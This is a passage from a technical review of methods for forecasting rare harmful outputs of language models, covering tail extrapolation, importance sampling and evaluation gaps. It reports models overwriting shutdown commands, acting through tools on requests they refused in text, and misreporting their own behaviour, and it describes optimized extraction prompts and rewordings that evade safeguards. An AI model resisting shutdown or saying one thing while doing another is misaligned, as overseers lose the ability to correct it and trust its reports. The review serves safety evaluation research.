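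Chiu and colleagues also found that a model's value rankings depend on the form of the question. When they asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values was more important, the rankings correlated weakly and negatively with those inferred from the dilemmas (−0.12 and −0.32). The questions in the 2025 forecasting work fall somewhere between the two forms, because they describe a situation, but only in a sentence or two, and the government question ends by asking which approach the model prefers.

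Models' descriptions of their own behavior are even less reliable. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 models to predict how often they would misbehave under various conditions. The average correlation with measured behavior was 0.04 across nine evaluations, and 0.19 on an evaluation of misaligned actions by agents. Models also predicted lower rates of harmful behavior for themselves than for AI agents in general. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found a correlation of only 0.09 between questionnaire answers and human ratings of what the models wrote. These results are only indirect evidence against the two-option format, because predicting a rate or filling in a questionnaire differs from choosing between two actions. Still, they make it risky to treat "I would accept the shutdown" as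 a description of what the model will do.

The gap between what a model says and what it does can be wide when it has tools. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, observed all six of their models refusing a harmful request in text while carrying it out through a tool call. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports that models made the tool call for up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. Both studies concern harmful requests from users, but the same mismatch could occur when a model faces a shutdown.

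*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a skeptical review of research on AI scheming, describes an experiment in which models were told to shut themselves down while working through math problems. Some overwrote the shutdown command, occasionally even after explicit instructions not to. Such experiments observe models' actions rather than their answers to a two-option question, but they can also force a choice. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) criticizes a well-known study of 16 models because its scenarios made a harmful action the only way for the model to preserve its goal. The review rates the overall evidence for self-preservation as weak but positive.

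The forecasts apply to agents only if the system prompts that most increase the probability of the misaligned letter also most increase misaligned actions. None of these studies tested that. A developer could test it fairly easily by running the model as an agent with the ten highest-scoring system prompts and with ten ordinary ones, then comparing how often it misbehaves. If it misbehaved equally often with both sets, even a perfect forecast of the letter probabilities would not help predict the agent's behavior.

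The developer could also replace the two-option question with repeated runs of a realistic scenario and use the share of misaligned runs as the elicitation probability. In Blandfort and Pawar's evaluation of misaligned agents, behavior in generated practice scenarios correlated at 0.56 with behavior in the real test, compared with 0.19 for self-reports. Across all nine evaluations, however, the average correlation for practice scenarios was only 0.14. Running a full scenario hundreds of times for each system prompt would also take far more compute than reading the probability of one answer letter.

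## Why the forecasts err

In the 2025 tests, forecasts of worst-query risk were too low only about a third of the time for misuse and a quarter of the time for misaligned choices. On real user prompts marked as toxic, they were too low for all eleven models that Schwarzer and Niekum tested. To explain how the method can miss in both directions, Schwarzer and Niekum split its error into three terms: noise in the ten fitted scores, a bend in the tail, and kinds of query that the evaluation set happens to lack.

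They measure how rare a score is by its depth, y = −ln S, where S is the share of queries that exceed the score. A score that one query in 1,000 exceeds has a depth of 6.9, and each further factor of ten adds 2.3. Let q(y) be the score at depth y, so that q(ln n) is the tail quantile Q(n). Write q′ for the slope of this curve at depth ln m, roughly where the highest evaluation score lies, and q″ for its curvature there. The error for the highest score in deployment is then

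forecast − actual = T + C − G + remainder.

The rank term T equals q′ξ, where ξ is a random number. The curvature term C is proportional to −q″. The missed-group term G, which Schwarzer and Niekum call the occupancy term, is never negative. A positive total means the forecast was too high.

The proof uses the fact that multiplying every score by a positive constant and adding another constant changes the forecast in the same way. Near depth ln m, a smooth curve q is close to a straight line, so the top ten scores are nearly equal to their depths multiplied by q′ and shifted. The depths of the top ten in a random sample follow the same distribution for every continuous score distribution. The linear part of the curve therefore contributes an error of q′ times a random number whose distribution doesn't depend on the model. The next term in the expansion of q contributes the error term with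 q″.

The remainder is negligible in large samples if the curve bends gently enough, as it does for exponential and log-normal tails. If the tail falls as a power of the score, or if the score has a hard upper limit, the remainder stays about as large as the rank term no matter how many queries the developer tests.

### The rank term

If the tail were perfectly straight, all of the forecast's error would come from the rank term. With ten fitted points, that term is positive on average whenever the deployment is at least as large as the evaluation set, so the forecast would be too high on average.

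The forecasts err partly because the method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as exactly a one-in-1,000 score, when its true rarity varies from test to test. In about 10% of tests, only one query in 10,000 would reach the highest score. An equally large error in the other direction, where one query in 100 would reach it, happens in about one in 23,000 tests. Because depth is a logarithm of rarity, these errors don't cancel, and the highest score is deeper on average than the method assumes.

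The average depth of the i-th highest of m scores is 1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/m. For m = 1,000, this average compares with the assumed depth, ln(m/i), as follows.

| Rank i | Assumed depth | Average true depth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.91 | 7.49 |
| 2 | 6.21 | 6.49 |
| 3 | 5.81 | 5.99 |
| 5 | 5.30 | 5.40 |
| 10 | 4.61 | 4.66 |

The method spreads the ten scores over 2.30 units of depth, but on average they span 2.83. It therefore underestimates the change in rarity behind the rise in score from tenth place to first, which makes the fitted line too steep. The overestimate grows the further the line extends.

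The direction of the regression adds to this. The method fits the line by minimizing squared errors in ln S, and the developer then solves it for the score. Minimizing squared errors in the score instead would give a line that rises more slowly with depth. The ratio of the slower slope to the faster one is the squared correlation between the ten scores and their assumed depths, so if that is 0.9, the method's line rises 11% faster.

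The method's choice to forecast Q(n) partly offsets these overestimates, because Q(n) is about 0.58q′ below the expected highest score among n queries. Schwarzer and Niekum add up all these effects for the set sizes in their password game, 44 evaluation queries and 891 deployment queries. The misjudged depths add 1.08q′, the direction of the regression adds 0.50q′, and the choice of Q(n) subtracts 0.58q′, so the forecast is too high by 1.00q′ on average.

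With ten points and a large evaluation set, the forecast is too high by an average of 0.318 × ln(n/m) + 0.061, in units of q′. The table's right-hand column converts this into the number of queries whose expected highest score would equal the average forecast.

| Ratio n/m | Average overestimate, in units of q′ | Equivalent number of queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.28 | 1.3n |
| 10 | 0.79 | 2.2n |
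| 100 | 1.53 | 4.6n |
| 1,000 | 2.26 | 9.6n |

The true line in the earlier worked example had a slope of −8, so q′ = 0.125. With 1,000 evaluation queries and 100,000 in deployment, the average overestimate would be 0.19 in the score, which would raise a probability of 0.027 to about 0.05. The formula also fits the red-teaming test by Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, who noticed that the overestimates grew with the length of the forecast.

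Many forecasts are too low even though ξ is positive on average, because ξ varies a lot from one evaluation set to the next. At the sizes used in the password game, the mean square of ξ is 10.4. The bias accounts for 1.0 of this and the natural variation in the deployment maximum for 1.6. The remaining 7.8, or three-quarters, comes from which queries happened to be in the evaluation set. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that about 40% of forecasts would be too low at ratios of n to m from 10 to 900 if the tail were perfectly straight.

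A perfect estimate of Q(n) would be too low in 63% of deployments. Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts were too low in 34% of cases for misuse and 24% for misaligned choices. The rank term could account for most of the drop from 63% to 34%, but probably not for all of the drop to 24%. A tail that bends toward lower scores may also have contributed to the drop for misaligned choices.

### What a developer can do about ten noisy points

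Schwarzer and Niekum derive a simple correction for the bias: reading the line at a smaller n. For 1,000 evaluation queries and a deployment of 100,000, their formula replaces n with n/3.2, or about 31,000. In the worked example, this roughly halves the forecast, from 0.021 to 0.011.

The correction reduces the typical error less. At the sizes of the password game, it lowers the mean square of ξ from 10.4 to 7.3. Reversing the regression, with each score placed at its average true depth, gives 6.9. No forecast that uses only the top ten scores, and shifts and scales with them, can get below 5.1. When the tail is straight, better formulas can therefore remove at most about half of the mean squared error, and the rest comes from using only ten points.

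Using more points helps much more, as long as they are all in the straight part of the tail. Schwarzer and Niekum calculated the squared error for a straight tail relative to the spread of the scores, with the deployment set about eight times as large as the evaluation set. This relative error was 0.74 with ten points, 0.16 with 50 and 0.018 with 1,000. Enlarging the evaluation set from 250 to 4,000 queries, while keeping the number of points and the ratio of the set sizes fixed, changed these values by at most 4%.

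That result suggests another explanation for why the forecasts of Jones and colleagues (2025) improved with larger evaluation sets. They conjectured that the top ten scores in a larger set lay further into the tail. But they compared sets of 100 and 1,000 at the same deployment sizes, so forecasts from the larger sets also had to extrapolate only a tenth as far. By a rough calculation, that alone would cut the typical error in the score by about a quarter if the tail were perfectly straight. The average log error they measured fell by a third. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from the shorter extrapolation, although the comparison is only approximate because the two errors are on different scales.

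The 2025 forecasts come without uncertainty ranges, but Angell and colleagues use a formula that supplies one part of such a range. If F(τ) is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that the worst of n queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

In the worked example, the fitted line implies that about one query in 800,000 has an elicitation probability above 0.05. A deployment of 100,000 queries therefore has about a 12% chance of including at least one such query, although the forecast for its worst query is only 0.021.

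This calculation treats F as known, so it leaves out the noise in the evaluation set, which is the larger source of error. A developer could include that noise fairly easily by simulating ξ, because its distribution is the same for every model. The resulting range would be valid only if the tail is straight and the evaluation set contains every important kind of query.

### The curvature term

The curvature term accounts for any bend in a tail that belongs to the Gumbel family. For normal scores, q″ is negative, so C is positive and the forecast is too high. For tails heavier than exponential, both signs are reversed and the forecast is too low.

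The table shows how both errors grow with rarity. It compares the standard normal distribution with one whose survival function is exp(−√x). The forecast for each distribution is a line through its one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 values (2.33 and 3.09 for the normal).

| Distribution | Rarity | Value on the line | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | One in 100,000 | 4.62 | 4.26 |
| Normal | One in a billion | 7.67 | 6.00 |
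| exp(−√x) | One in 100,000 | 101 | 133 |
| exp(−√x) | One in a billion | 207 | 429 |

Schwarzer and Niekum show that within the Gumbel family the curvature term becomes small relative to the rank term as the evaluation set grows, but they caution that it may still matter at the sizes they used. The decline can be very slow. For log-normal scores, the ratio of q″ to q′ shrinks in proportion to 1/√(ln m), so increasing the number of evaluation queries, m, from 1,000 to a million reduces the ratio by only about 30%.

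Curvature in the tail can also hide the rank term. A slightly heavy tail lowers the forecast while the ten noisy points raise it, and the two effects may nearly cancel at one deployment size. They may not cancel at another, because they change at different rates as n/m changes. Accurate forecasts for deployments ten times the size of the test therefore don't show that the tail is straight.

### Kinds of query that the test misses

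The most dangerous error comes from a kind of query that is too rare to appear in the evaluation set but common enough to appear in deployment. Suppose one query in 20,000 uses a trick that makes a harmful answer likely. An evaluation set of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing no such query, while a deployment of 90,000 has a 99% chance of containing at least one.

The ten highest evaluation scores then all come from ordinary queries, and the line describes only those. In the formula, G is roughly how far the riskiest unusual query lies above the highest score the ordinary queries would have produced. G is subtracted, so it always lowers the forecast.

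Suppose the ordinary queries follow the line in the worked example and each unusual query has an elicitation probability of 0.5. If a test includes no unusual query, the forecast for 90,000 queries is about 0.02, which is 25 times too low. In the 5% of tests that do include one, its elicitation probability is the highest, far above the other nine, and a line fitted to those ten points forecasts more than 0.99. The developer's forecast therefore depends on luck, and in neither case is it close to the true value of 0.5.

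Fitting a better curve to the same scores would not fix the forecast errors. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no method that sees only common inputs can predict the rare scores. They propose fine-tuning the model so that its tail becomes easier to forecast.

Schwarzer and Niekum's password game shows how large the error can get. Most of its prompts come from four families of moderately effective attacks, but 0.32% end in a string of tokens that an automated search optimized to extract the password. A test of 44 prompts usually includes none of these optimized prompts, while a deployment of 891 usually includes at least one. In a version with stricter instructions to the model, the riskiest prompt had more than a 90% chance of extracting the password in 31 of 35 prompt sets. For one of the other four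 sets, they split the prompts at random 200 times, and the root-mean-square error of the forecast was 5.3 orders of magnitude. Because they designed the game to make the forecast usually fail, these results can't be used to estimate how often forecasts fail in general.

Missing a whole group of queries when sampling was much less likely to cause errors in the 2025 misuse experiments than in real traffic. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries for each substance from one set of instructions, which probably made them fairly similar. The system prompts for the misaligned-choice tests were more varied, but they were spread evenly across 21 fields of work. Each field would appear about 48 times in a sample of 1,000, so none was likely to be missing. Real traffic isn't guaranteed to be spread this evenly. People who attack a model tend to reuse and share particular tricks, so harmful queries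 form clusters of very different sizes.

Angell and colleagues' test of forecasts for unseen queries was also mild in this respect. They wrote 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, then used 30% of the resulting 7,725 queries for evaluation and 70% for deployment, so the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set. If they divided the paraphrases at random, nearly every request in the deployment set would also have had a version in the evaluation set.

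A developer can also look directly for kinds of query missing from the sample. Jones and colleagues discuss optimization as an alternative to forecasting, either by searching for prompts that produce a behavior or by fine-tuning the model to show it. A search can find an attack that no sampled query uses, but it can also find one so rare that no user would send it. It can miss a real danger if it covers the wrong kinds of input or gets stuck. Forecasting and searching therefore fail in different ways, and Jones and colleagues think that weighing one against the other could lead to better deployment decisions.

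### What real user prompts showed

Schwarzer and Niekum took their toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations between real users and ChatGPT, and scored them by the probability of an offensive first word. The eleven models came from two open families and ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The errors showed no trend with model size.

For one set of 2,300 prompts, scored with the 600-million-parameter version of Qwen3, the forecast was far too low. Schwarzer and Niekum fitted the line to the 50 highest scores among 250 of the prompts and forecast the highest score among the other 2,050. The riskiest of those had a 3.2% chance of producing an offensive first word, but the forecast was about 0.05%, or 1.8 orders of magnitude lower. They picked this set to illustrate a large error, but eight of the 40 sets they held out had larger underestimates.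 Neither scarce data nor a long extrapolation explains the error, because the fit used five times as many points as usual and the forecast covered less than ten times as many prompts as the sample.

The rank term doesn't explain the underestimates either, because with between five and 50 points its average is usually positive and at worst slightly negative. The underestimates must come from tails that are heavier than exponential, from missed kinds of prompt, or from both. These two causes are hard to separate in practice because a mixture of many small groups of increasingly risky prompts can itself produce a heavy tail.

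Schwarzer and Niekum compared four risk scores on WildChat and found that the size of the error terms varied by score. A correction that works for one behavior may therefore fail for another, even on the same prompts.

WildChat provides only one kind of real evidence. An offensive first word is a much milder failure than instructions for a weapon, and prompts marked toxic are a small, unusual part of what users send.

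### When the queries change

All three terms describe the error when the evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. If they come from different ones, the error has a fourth term, the gap between the two distributions' scores at the deployment depth. A larger evaluation set can eventually include a rare kind of query from the same distribution, but not a kind that users start sending only after release.

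The gap can be large even when the two distributions are almost identical. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that it can be arbitrarily large at a large enough deployment size, however small the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Wasserstein distance between the distributions are. Suppose that after release, a new attack replaces one ordinary query in a million. A comparison of samples from before and after release would almost certainly show no difference, but a billion queries would include about 1,000 attacks.

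In the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum tested a more obvious change by drawing evaluation prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and deployment prompts from the others. The squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. A developer who tests a model on polite requests and releases it to determined attackers would make a similar mistake.

Jones and colleagues hope that past queries represent future ones for many risks, so that a developer can build a suitable evaluation set from earlier usage or a small beta test. They acknowledge that a beta test does not cover changes over time, that users may find new uses for a model as its capabilities improve, and that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

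Attackers can also share tricks that work. If an effective trick accounts for one query in 20,000 and someone posts it on a popular forum, it could soon account for one in 200. A forecast based on last month's queries would not reflect the increase.

### From 90,000 queries to billions

The error terms make it possible to test Jones and colleagues' claim that forecasts for billions of queries require "only … slightly more extrapolation on the log-log plot".

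With 1,000 evaluation queries, the ten fitted scores are centered on a depth of about 5.4, or one query in 220. A forecast for 100,000 queries extends the line 6.1 units of depth beyond that point, and a forecast for a billion extends it 15.3 units, so an error in the slope has 2.5 times the effect on the billion-query forecast. In the worked example, the forecast for a billion queries is 0.29, but it would be 0.66 if the riskiest evaluation query had a probability of 0.003 instead of 0.001.

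The bias also grows, and at a ratio of a million to one the average overestimate is about 4.5q′, so the average forecast for a billion queries is the highest score expected among 86 billion. The error from curvature also grows. For the normal distribution in the earlier table, the line is too high by 0.35 at one in 100,000 and by 1.67 at one in a billion.

These errors look less serious once the scores become probabilities, because the worst-query risk can't exceed 1. If the scores in the worked example were normally distributed, the true risk for a billion queries would be about 0.10, compared with the forecast of 0.29. A developer who only wants to know whether any of a billion queries will be dangerous might make the same decision with either number.

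Groups of queries missing from the evaluation set are a bigger problem for the claim. Increasing the deployment from 90,000 queries to a billion brings in every kind of query with a frequency between one in 90,000 and one in a billion. A pool of 100,000 would contain few of these, so the 2025 experiments provide almost no evidence about how risky they are. "Slightly more extrapolation" is an accurate description of the distance on the plot only if the evaluation set grows too. Forecasting from a million evaluation queries to a billion deployment queries involves a ratio of 1,000, close to the longest forecast that Jones and colleagues tested. The rank term would then be no worse than in their experiments, but the shape of the tail beyond one in 100,000 would still be an assumption.

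### Refitting the forecast on live traffic

Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release. A developer could use the highest probability so far to judge how close the model has come to the behavior, and the fitted line to estimate how much longer the deployment could continue at low risk. In the worked example, the forecast reaches 0.05 at about 800,000 queries. At 100,000 queries a day, the developer would have about eight days to add safeguards or investigate the riskiest queries.

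Scoring real users' queries during deployment would ease several of the method's limitations. The scores would reflect changes in the kind of query as they happened, and the developer could refit the line if new scores departed from it. Each refit would also use more queries. After a million queries, a trick used in one query in 20,000 would have appeared about 50 times, and the developer could fit the line to hundreds of scores instead of ten.

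Monitoring works less well against sudden changes. A new attack appears in the data only after someone uses it, and if the developer can't allow a behavior even once, the first successful use is too late. An attacker who adapts within an hour could also stay ahead of a forecast that the developer refits once a day.

Monitoring every query could also take a lot of compute. Even the fixed-sentence measure would add 19 forward passes to each live query, one per substance, and sampling would take far more compute. A large developer would probably score only a sample of its traffic, which could again miss groups of queries. For example, if one query in ten million uses a particular trick, a billion queries would contain about 100 that use it. A random 0.1% of that traffic would be an evaluation set of a million queries, with a 90% chance of containing none of them.

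## Estimating rare outputs with fewer samples

A forecast can also be wrong because the line was fitted to inaccurate elicitation probabilities. Most of the measures that Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used cover only one exact sentence, word or letter, and the one that covers complete answers needs many samples. If an output has probability p, an estimate from k samples has a relative standard error of about 1/√(kp). Measuring a probability of one in 10,000 to within 10% therefore takes about a million samples, and an evaluation set of 1,000 such queries would take about a billion.

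Several papers from 2026 reduce the number of samples needed to estimate how often a rare behavior occurs. Most of them sample from a model in which the behavior is common, then estimate how common it is in the original model.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling, which Wu and Hilton applied to random inputs, also works on outputs. The developer samples from an altered version of the model that shows the behavior more often, and gives each output a weight that corrects for the alteration. Keep P(o | x) and B(o) from the definition of elicitation probability, and write A(o | x) for the altered model's probability of giving output o. After k outputs from the altered model, the estimate is

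p̂(x) = (1/k) Σ [P(oᵢ | x) / A(oᵢ | x)] · B(oᵢ).

The altered model's probability for an output is computed as it writes the output, and one forward pass of the original model over the same text gives the original's probability. The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every harmful output that the original can.

Suppose the original model has two ways of answering a dangerous request and otherwise refuses.

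| Output | Original model | Altered model | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, first wording | 0.00008 | 0.2 | 0.0004 |
| Harmful, second wording | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 |
| Refusal | 0.9999 | 0.7 | Not counted |

In 1,000 outputs from the altered model, about 200 have the first wording and 100 the second. The weights add up to 200 × 0.0004 + 100 × 0.0002 = 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0001, the correct elicitation probability. The same number of outputs from the original model would probably include no harmful answers.

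Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error of such an estimate into two parts. Let r be the share of the altered model's outputs that are harmful. Let D measure how far its mix of harmful outputs differs from the original's, with D = 0 if it makes every harmful output more likely by the same factor. The relative variance of the estimate is then

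[(1 − r) + D] / (r · k).

In the example, r is 0.3 and D is 0.08, so with 1,000 outputs the standard error is about 5% of the true value. Direct sampling would need about 3.8 million outputs to be as precise.

### When the altered model misses a harmful answer

Needing fewer samples depends on the altered model failing in the same ways as the original. Suppose the altered model gives the first wording, which is the more likely one under the original, only once in a million outputs. That wording now has a weight of 80. In 99.9% of tests with 1,000 outputs, it never appears, and the estimate is about 0.00002, which is five times too low. In the remaining tests, it usually appears once, and the estimate is about 0.08, which is 800 times too high. The estimate is correct only when averaged over many tests.

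A developer would have trouble noticing this. The true value of D has risen from 0.08 to about 64,000, but in nearly every test all the harmful outputs have the same weight, so the estimate looks very stable. Yang and colleagues warn that equal weights in a sample do not show that the altered model covers all the important ways of failing.

The rare overestimates would be especially harmful to the Gumbel-tail method, even though each query's estimate is correct on average, because the method uses only the ten highest scores. If a developer tests 1,000 queries that all match this example, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets the inflated estimate. If one does, the fitted line forecasts a probability of about 95% for the worst of 100,000 queries, when the true figure is 0.01%.

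In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum point out that building a good altered model usually requires the information that importance sampling is supposed to provide. They also object that the method must produce many failures during testing, which may be unacceptable if each failure does real damage. This matters more for an agent with access to real systems than for a model that writes text nobody will read.

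Yang and colleagues tested their own version of importance sampling on events whose true probabilities they could calculate, such as whether a given token appears anywhere in an output. They used GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, they took 128 outputs per estimate, and 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of 15 of the true value. That is good accuracy for events this rare, but among 1,000 queries, the other 5% would be 50 estimates with larger errors, and any large overestimates among them could fill the top ten.

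Their method also prepares a separate altered model for each event, which takes 38,400 outputs. Including those, direct sampling needed more than 800 times as many outputs as their method for token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. For one event with a probability of about one in 10,000, in which three common words had to appear in order, their method needed more than twice as many outputs as direct sampling.

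### Harmful answers from five open models

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on complete answers to their 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. The requests include no tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer from each of the five models under direct sampling.

| Model | One output at temperature 0 | 10,000 outputs at temperature 1 |
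| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 outputs had been sampled per request, and to more requests after that.

Direct sampling on this scale took 3.1 million outputs per model. To need fewer, Angell and colleagues made altered versions of each model that refuse less often. A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers but makes them less like the original model's, so they used 10% of the requests to find the best compromise. They then used the same altered model for every request, so they didn't have to prepare a new one each time.

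With 1,000 outputs per request, most of the estimates agreed with the direct counts from 10,000. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. With 500 outputs, it also gave a non-zero estimate for more requests than direct sampling did with 1,000. This helps the Gumbel-tail method, which can't use estimates of zero.

Importance sampling also needed fewer samples for two kinds of misbehavior that users don't ask for: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and invented facts. For each, Angell and colleagues tested two models on 20 leading questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

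None of these comparisons covers very rare outputs. The smallest non-zero count in 10,000 outputs corresponds to a probability of 10⁻⁴, and the comparison for harmful requests left out requests with a count of zero. A request with a true probability of 10⁻⁴ has a 37% chance of a zero count. If its count is not zero, the count overstates the probability by a factor of about 1.6 on average, so even a perfect importance-sampling estimate would look too low in comparison. The experiment therefore supports the method for probabilities of about 10⁻³ and above, gives rough support near 10⁻⁴, and does not test smaller estimates.

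### How much the wording matters

Because each estimate needed fewer samples, Angell and colleagues could measure many versions of each request. They had Grok-3, a model from xAI, reword each request 25 times, without asking it to make the requests more effective. Grok-3 refused to reword four requests on biological security, which left 309. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 0.19 with the most harmful rewording. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate rose from about one in eight million to 0.28.

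The smallest of these estimates could be far too low, because the altered model may have missed the original's most likely harmful answers. Checking the estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4 would take trillions of direct samples. But direct sampling also showed the effect of rewording, without relying on such small values. Angell and colleagues sampled 100 outputs for each of 100 requests, once with the original wording and once with the rewording that had the highest estimate. With rewording, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

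That comparison uses the worst of 25 rewordings, so a typical rewording would have a smaller effect. Some rewordings also soften the request. For example, one request about disputing a credit card charge mentions tricking the store, but its rewording doesn't. A model that answers the softer version more often may be responding to the difference in meaning.

An evaluation set with one wording per subject can still miss most of the risk. If users phrase a request in many ways, the highest elicitation probability may come from an unusual phrasing of a common request, so the developer needs to sample phrasings as well as subjects.

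### Their forecast for unseen queries

Angell and colleagues tested their formula for the worst of n queries, 1 − F(τ)ⁿ, on the 7,725 rewordings, using 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment. Their plotted forecasts agreed well with the results on the deployment part.

This test provides little evidence about the Gumbel-tail method, because Angell and colleagues did not fit a tail. They discuss extreme value theory, but their F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with an estimate of at most τ. For any threshold above the highest evaluation estimate, F(τ) is 1, so the forecast chance of exceeding it is zero. Yet the riskiest of all 7,725 queries had a 70% chance of being in the deployment part.

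When n is the size of the whole deployment part, about 5,400 queries, the forecast is about 90% for a threshold just below the highest evaluation estimate and zero for one just above it. With a million queries, it would be almost exactly 100% below that estimate and still zero above it. For large deployments, the method therefore amounts to assuming that the worst query will be as risky as the worst one in the evaluation. Jones and colleagues used that assumption as a baseline for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and their own forecasts were much more accurate there.

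The test was also mild, because the deployment part was only about 2.3 times as large as the evaluation part and both covered the same subjects. Angell and colleagues describe a random split of the rewordings and mention no grouping by original request. With such a split, the chance that none of a request's 25 rewordings fall in the evaluation part is 0.7²⁵, or about one in 7,500.

The result shows that some rewordings of a request can predict the risk of others. Keeping all 25 rewordings of a request on the same side of the split would have tested the harder case, in which users ask about something new. Angell and colleagues suggest that their estimates could improve the 2025 forecasts, but they did not fit the Gumbel-tail line to those estimates.

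### A path between two versions of a model

Pernice and Aranguri also start from a less safe version of the model, but they don't weight its outputs. Their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, blends the two versions and measures how quickly harmful answers become rarer as the blend approaches the original. For each token, the blended model uses the logits

z(α) = α · z(original) + (1 − α) · z(less safe),

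so α = 1 is the original model and α = 0 is the less safe one. Pernice and Aranguri found that once the compliance rate (the share of outputs that comply with the request) is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. They measure the rate at values of α where compliance is still common, fit the line and extend it to α = 1.

Suppose the blended model complies in 40% of outputs at α = 0.6, 13% at α = 0.65 and 4% at α = 0.7. The rate falls tenfold for each rise of 0.1 in α, so extending the line to α = 1 gives an estimate of 0.004%, or one in 25,000. A few hundred outputs are enough to fit the line, whereas 25,000 outputs from the original model would contain only one compliant answer on average. The method assumes that the line stays straight all the way from α = 0.7 to α = 1. Even if it does, a 10% error in the slope would change the estimate by a factor of about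 two.

The fitting procedure may also bias the slope. It moves toward α = 1 in steps of 0.05 and stops when no output at a step complies. A low rate therefore enters the fit only if the sample contains a compliant output by chance, which probably makes the line too shallow and the estimate too high.

Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, an open model with four billion parameters, using 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. They kept the requests that the model never complied with in 100 outputs, then split them into those it complied with at least once in 100,000 outputs and those it never did. The score was the chance that a request from the first group got a higher estimate than one from the second. Logit Path Extrapolation matched the score of direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer outputs.

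This score depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would not change if every estimate were 1,000 times too high. The Gumbel-tail forecast also depends on their values. If every probability in the earlier worked example were ten times too high, the forecast for 100,000 queries would rise from 0.021 to about 0.13. The experiment shows that the estimates can be used to find the requests most worth testing further, which would help a developer decide how to allocate a large sampling budget, but it doesn't show how accurate the probabilities are.

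Some requests also end up in the wrong group. A request with a true probability of one in 100,000 has a 37% chance of producing no compliant answer in 100,000 outputs, which would misclassify it. A single mistake by the judge model can also put a request in the wrong group.

In the same test, the method clearly beat importance sampling. But Pernice and Aranguri drew the outputs for importance sampling directly from the less safe version, whereas Angell and colleagues had looked for a better compromise between the two models. The comparison therefore probably understates how well importance sampling could do when well tuned.

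The method's practical advantage is that it works with any pass/fail result. For example, a developer could run a whole multi-turn attack against each blended model and record whether it succeeded. A Gumbel-tail forecast based on these estimates would require two extrapolations, first from the blended models to the original and then from the evaluation set to the deployment, and an error in the first would carry over into the second.

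### Sampling from the original model only

Other methods don't need a less safe version of the model. Liu and colleagues sample every token from the original model but stop at intervals to decide which partial answers to continue. Suppose they start 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and after a few tokens two of them look likely to become harmful. They replace those two with 50 copies, each with a weight of 0.0004, and cut the other 98 to 50, each with a weight of 0.0196, so the total weight is still 1. If five of the 50 promising copies end in a harmful answer and none of the others does, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.002.

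Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average, however they choose which partial answers to copy. They use the model's internal activations to make that choice, and report that the method is more efficient than direct sampling on safety-related tasks. A developer who changes the definition of a harmful answer can also reuse the same outputs, because they do not come from a model altered to produce one particular behavior. But the method can only copy promising partial answers that are already in the sample. If only one in a million outputs starts to comply, a run of a few thousand will usually contain none to copy.

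In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) repeatedly cut an output short, let the model rewrite the rest, and keep or reject the new version by a rule that favors unusual outputs. They used this method to study how often a tiny model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried it on their own token events, they found no examples of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

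For behaviors defined by a single token, Yang and colleagues used a simpler technique to obtain their reference values. They sampled ordinary outputs and, at each position until the token first appeared, recorded the probability the model gave the token. The sum of these probabilities, averaged over outputs, equals the probability that the token appears in an output.

This technique might improve the sampled key-word measure that Jones and colleagues used for Claude 3.5 Haiku, at least for key words that are single tokens. Every output would contribute a small positive number, so no query would have an estimate of zero, but the estimate could still be far too low. If the model starts to comply in only one of 10,000 outputs, and gives the key word only after that, a sample of 100 would usually contain only refusals, in which the key word is very unlikely at every position.

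### Does the pattern come from the prompts or the model?

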